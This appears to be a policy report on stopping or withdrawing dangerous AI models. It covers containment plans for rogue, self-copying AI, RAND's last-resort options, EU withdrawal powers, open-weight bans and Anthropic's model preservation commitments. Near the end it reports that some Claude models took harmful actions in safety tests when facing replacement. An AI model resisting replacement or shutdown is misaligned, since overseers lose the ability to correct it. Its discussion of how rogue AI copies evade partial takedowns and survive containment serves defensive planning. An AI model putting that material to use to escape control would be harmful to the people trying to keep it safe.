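| Announcing a way back | The conditions for the model's return | A promise that the developer has to keep |

Restricting access is useful when the danger depends on how much someone uses the system. A limit of ten requests an hour would hamper someone who needs thousands of attempts to break into a network, but not someone who needs a single recipe for a poison.

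Quiet repair is attractive because it draws little attention, but it leaves customers unaware that they should check their own systems for damage, and other developers unaware that their models may have the same fault. A company can limit this harm by telling both groups privately, although anyone it tells could leak the news.

Broad takedown notices catch copies that a narrow list would miss, but they also affect bystanders, who complain and keep the story in the news. Anthropic cut its Claude Code request to 97 repositories after GitHub had disabled more than 8,100. A broad notice is worth sending only if it catches more additional copies than the extra publicity prompts people to make. Police can also attack a criminal seller's reputation, but this does little against a free file, because the file works just as well for people who distrust whoever made it.

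If the developer announces a plan to restore the model, customers have a reason to wait instead of switching, and people who fear losing it for good have less reason to archive what they can. This works only if people believe the announcement and the developer can fix the fault. But a return date set too early puts pressure on the developer to restore the model before it is safe.

### Acting before the cause is clear

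Waiting for better estimates can do as much damage as acting on poor ones. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, decision-makers can keep postponing the response while they look for more evidence.

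Delay also makes a shutdown more disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had come to depend on either. A model that thousands of companies have built into their products is much harder to withdraw, and more of its users will need a substitute.

In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, says in its *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system has gone wrong. The guidebook therefore calls for every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, setting out what to do with the system during those weeks. Such a plan could also name the person who may order a shutdown and the hour by which that person must decide, whether or not the estimates are ready.

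Gruetzemacher recommends different responses for accidents and for systems that deliberately resist control. If AI systems cause an accident while interacting too quickly for people to supervise, an automatic circuit-breaker should disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system resists control, people should take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

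Starting with mild steps limits the damage if the alarm is false. But a partial takedown also warns a hostile system and leaves copies that can react. For agents that can copy themselves, one nearly complete action is better than several partial ones, by the previous section's arithmetic. A planner could reduce this trade-off by using the mild steps to find copies and then removing them all at once.

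Gruetzemacher's plan allows for rebound. If people lift containment before removing the threat, the danger may return to nearly its earlier level, because dormant copies can restart once their machines are back online. The paper recommends first restarting computers in a "safe mode" to check them. It doesn't estimate whether containment might leave more copies than there would have been without it.

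### RAND's study of last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic measures against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and threatens people's survival. The measures were chosen because the United States might be able to take them alone and at short notice.

| Measure | Damage it could do | Why it might fail |
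|---|---|---|
| Exploding nuclear weapons in space to produce electromagnetic pulses | Loss of power, computing and communications over huge areas, and perhaps nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield computers, and a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions |
| Shutting down the internet | Disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control and industry | Data can take many other routes, and existing copies would survive |
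| Releasing other AI programs against it | Less damage to infrastructure, but people could lose control of the programs | A program with enough restrictions to be safe may be too weak to win |

The pulse would damage electronics by inducing high voltages in wires and antennas. At full strength it would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, but a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of an attack.

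The internet has no single off switch. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, stored records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. Cutting the physical connections would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

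Vermeer considers two kinds of counter-program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both have the weaknesses of Welchia, the counter-worm of 2003, and Vermeer warns that such tools could become "a secondary problem". An off switch would make the vermin easier to remove afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

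Vermeer's study covers backfire in the broad sense of an intervention that does more harm than it prevents. He argues that a pulse makes sense only if it would do more damage to the AI's ability to threaten people than to people's ability to respond. If the AI could restore itself from backups, people would have to fight it without the computers, power and communications that the attack had destroyed. Vermeer writes less about backfire by copying, and doesn't estimate how much faster a rogue AI might spread if it detected the attack.

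Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention and advance planning matter more. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but suggests they would probably be better wherever defenders can identify the machines involved.

### Official guidance and powers to withdraw a model

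Governments have prepared more for attacks on AI systems than for models that have to be stopped. NIST, the US standards agency, published its current guide to cybersecurity incidents in 2025. In May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) still described changes to it for AI as potential. NIST plans separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety, according to its *AI incident response sketching problem space*. A playbook from CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, covers voluntary sharing of information about AI incidents.

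The 2012 edition of NIST's guide warned that disconnecting an infected computer can do extra damage if a malicious program detects the lost connection and responds by wiping or encrypting the disk. Similarly, before people responding to an AI incident cut off an agent, they should check what its programs on other machines will do when its messages stop.

Responders may also have to find out whose agent they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a US national security committee facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to know who was behind the attack before choosing an international response. In February 2025, China added AI security incidents to its list of potential national emergencies, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

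Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such a request could work as completely as the Fable 5 order if the model runs only on its developer's servers, but it would leave other people's copies of an open-weight model in place.

Modified versions are even harder to reach. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, whereas removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. Someone who only removes safeguards therefore falls well below the threshold at which a modifier takes on a developer's duties.

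Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to estimate whether a withdrawal would lead to more copies, but it lets the Commission's AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The two sides could work through the estimates during these talks. But if news of the talks got out, users of an open-weight model could archive the files in the meantime.

### Whether to ban open-weight models

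*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both signalled that they wanted to rein in open-weight models. *Responsibility follows control* reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending such models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban but supported compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

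A common objection to a ban is that it would come too late. Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI, argues that people around the world share weights within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only those who obey the law. MacCarthy (2026) replies in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on a cloud company's servers, and that a ban could cover both. MacCarthy would ban only open-weight models that fail a safety assessment.

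MacCarthy accepts that this would drive dangerous models underground and considers it an advantage, because ordinary companies and users would avoid them there. The article compares this to gun bans, which is weak evidence because guns are much harder to copy than models. Torrents and private copies also give determined users more options than MacCarthy allows for. The argument is stronger for casual users, most of whom seem to rely on the main hosts.

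Gomes considers backfire more directly, arguing that restrictions without a supervised alternative move people to informal channels, foreign providers and other places where nobody can see what they do. As evidence, the paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion did more harm than the restrictions prevented, and neither example concerns a ban on open-weight models.

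Gomes discusses one remedy, which is to subsidise access to models on monitored cloud services. This would reduce *i* in the inequality without reducing *r*, because people with a legitimate need could use those services. Gomes acknowledges that it would be less effective against attackers who want to avoid supervision.

The choice therefore depends partly on whether casual users or a few skilled attackers cause most of the harm, because a ban might only hide the skilled attackers from view. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* instead objects that a ban on Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Both objections apply even if the ban removes every copy.

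*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese models by mid-October 2026. A Senate proposal would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, among others, along with "derivative models" made from them by further training, compression or distillation. Including derivatives is meant to prevent people from getting round the rule by renaming or slightly altering a model. But the proposal also treats a model derived substantially from the original's outputs as equivalent to the original, however weak the imitation is. That mistake does little harm in a purchasing rule, but it would exaggerate the number of dangerous copies in a count of the kind used above.

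The same article reports that Anthropic, which introduced new defences against distillation in October, warned that people copying models would move to less protected services if only some AI developers adopted such defences. The company asked other American developers and cloud companies to act too. A takedown should cover all hosts at once for much the same reason.

Some proposals focus on the decision to release a model, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends several levels of openness, chosen by risk assessment. Government bodies recognise that restricting a release is among the strongest safeguards, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds no clear mechanism for doing so. If a developer never releases a model, there are no outside copies to remove unless somebody steals the weights. People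 who wanted the model may still turn to a similar one from another developer, so even a decision to withhold it requires an estimate of how many would switch.

### Promising to preserve retired models

Anthropic has tried to reduce the chance that a model will resist its own removal. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) gives several reasons for changing how the company retires models. One is that some Claude models took harmful actions in safety tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

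Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model that sees significant use for as long as the company exists, according to *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*. When it retires a model, it will also write a report that includes an interview with the model. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

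Of all these plans, preserving a model's weights deals most directly with its reaction to being stopped. If a model resists because it expects permanent deletion, a credible promise to keep its weights removes one reason to resist. But a model might also object to losing its influence or leaving a task unfinished, and storing its weights would not address either objection. *On model weight preservation* questions the policy, though it says the idea may seem good at first sight. *Model weight preservation* calls the policy a good precedent but doubtful as a direct intervention.

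Anthropic could check whether the promise works by repeating its replacement tests and telling the model about the promise in only one of two otherwise identical groups of runs. Fewer harmful actions in that group would be evidence that the promise helps, although the model might behave differently if it recognised the test.

The policy also preserves a copy of every retired model, including any that Anthropic withdraws for being dangerous. The company will have to protect those weights from theft long after it stops earning money from them.
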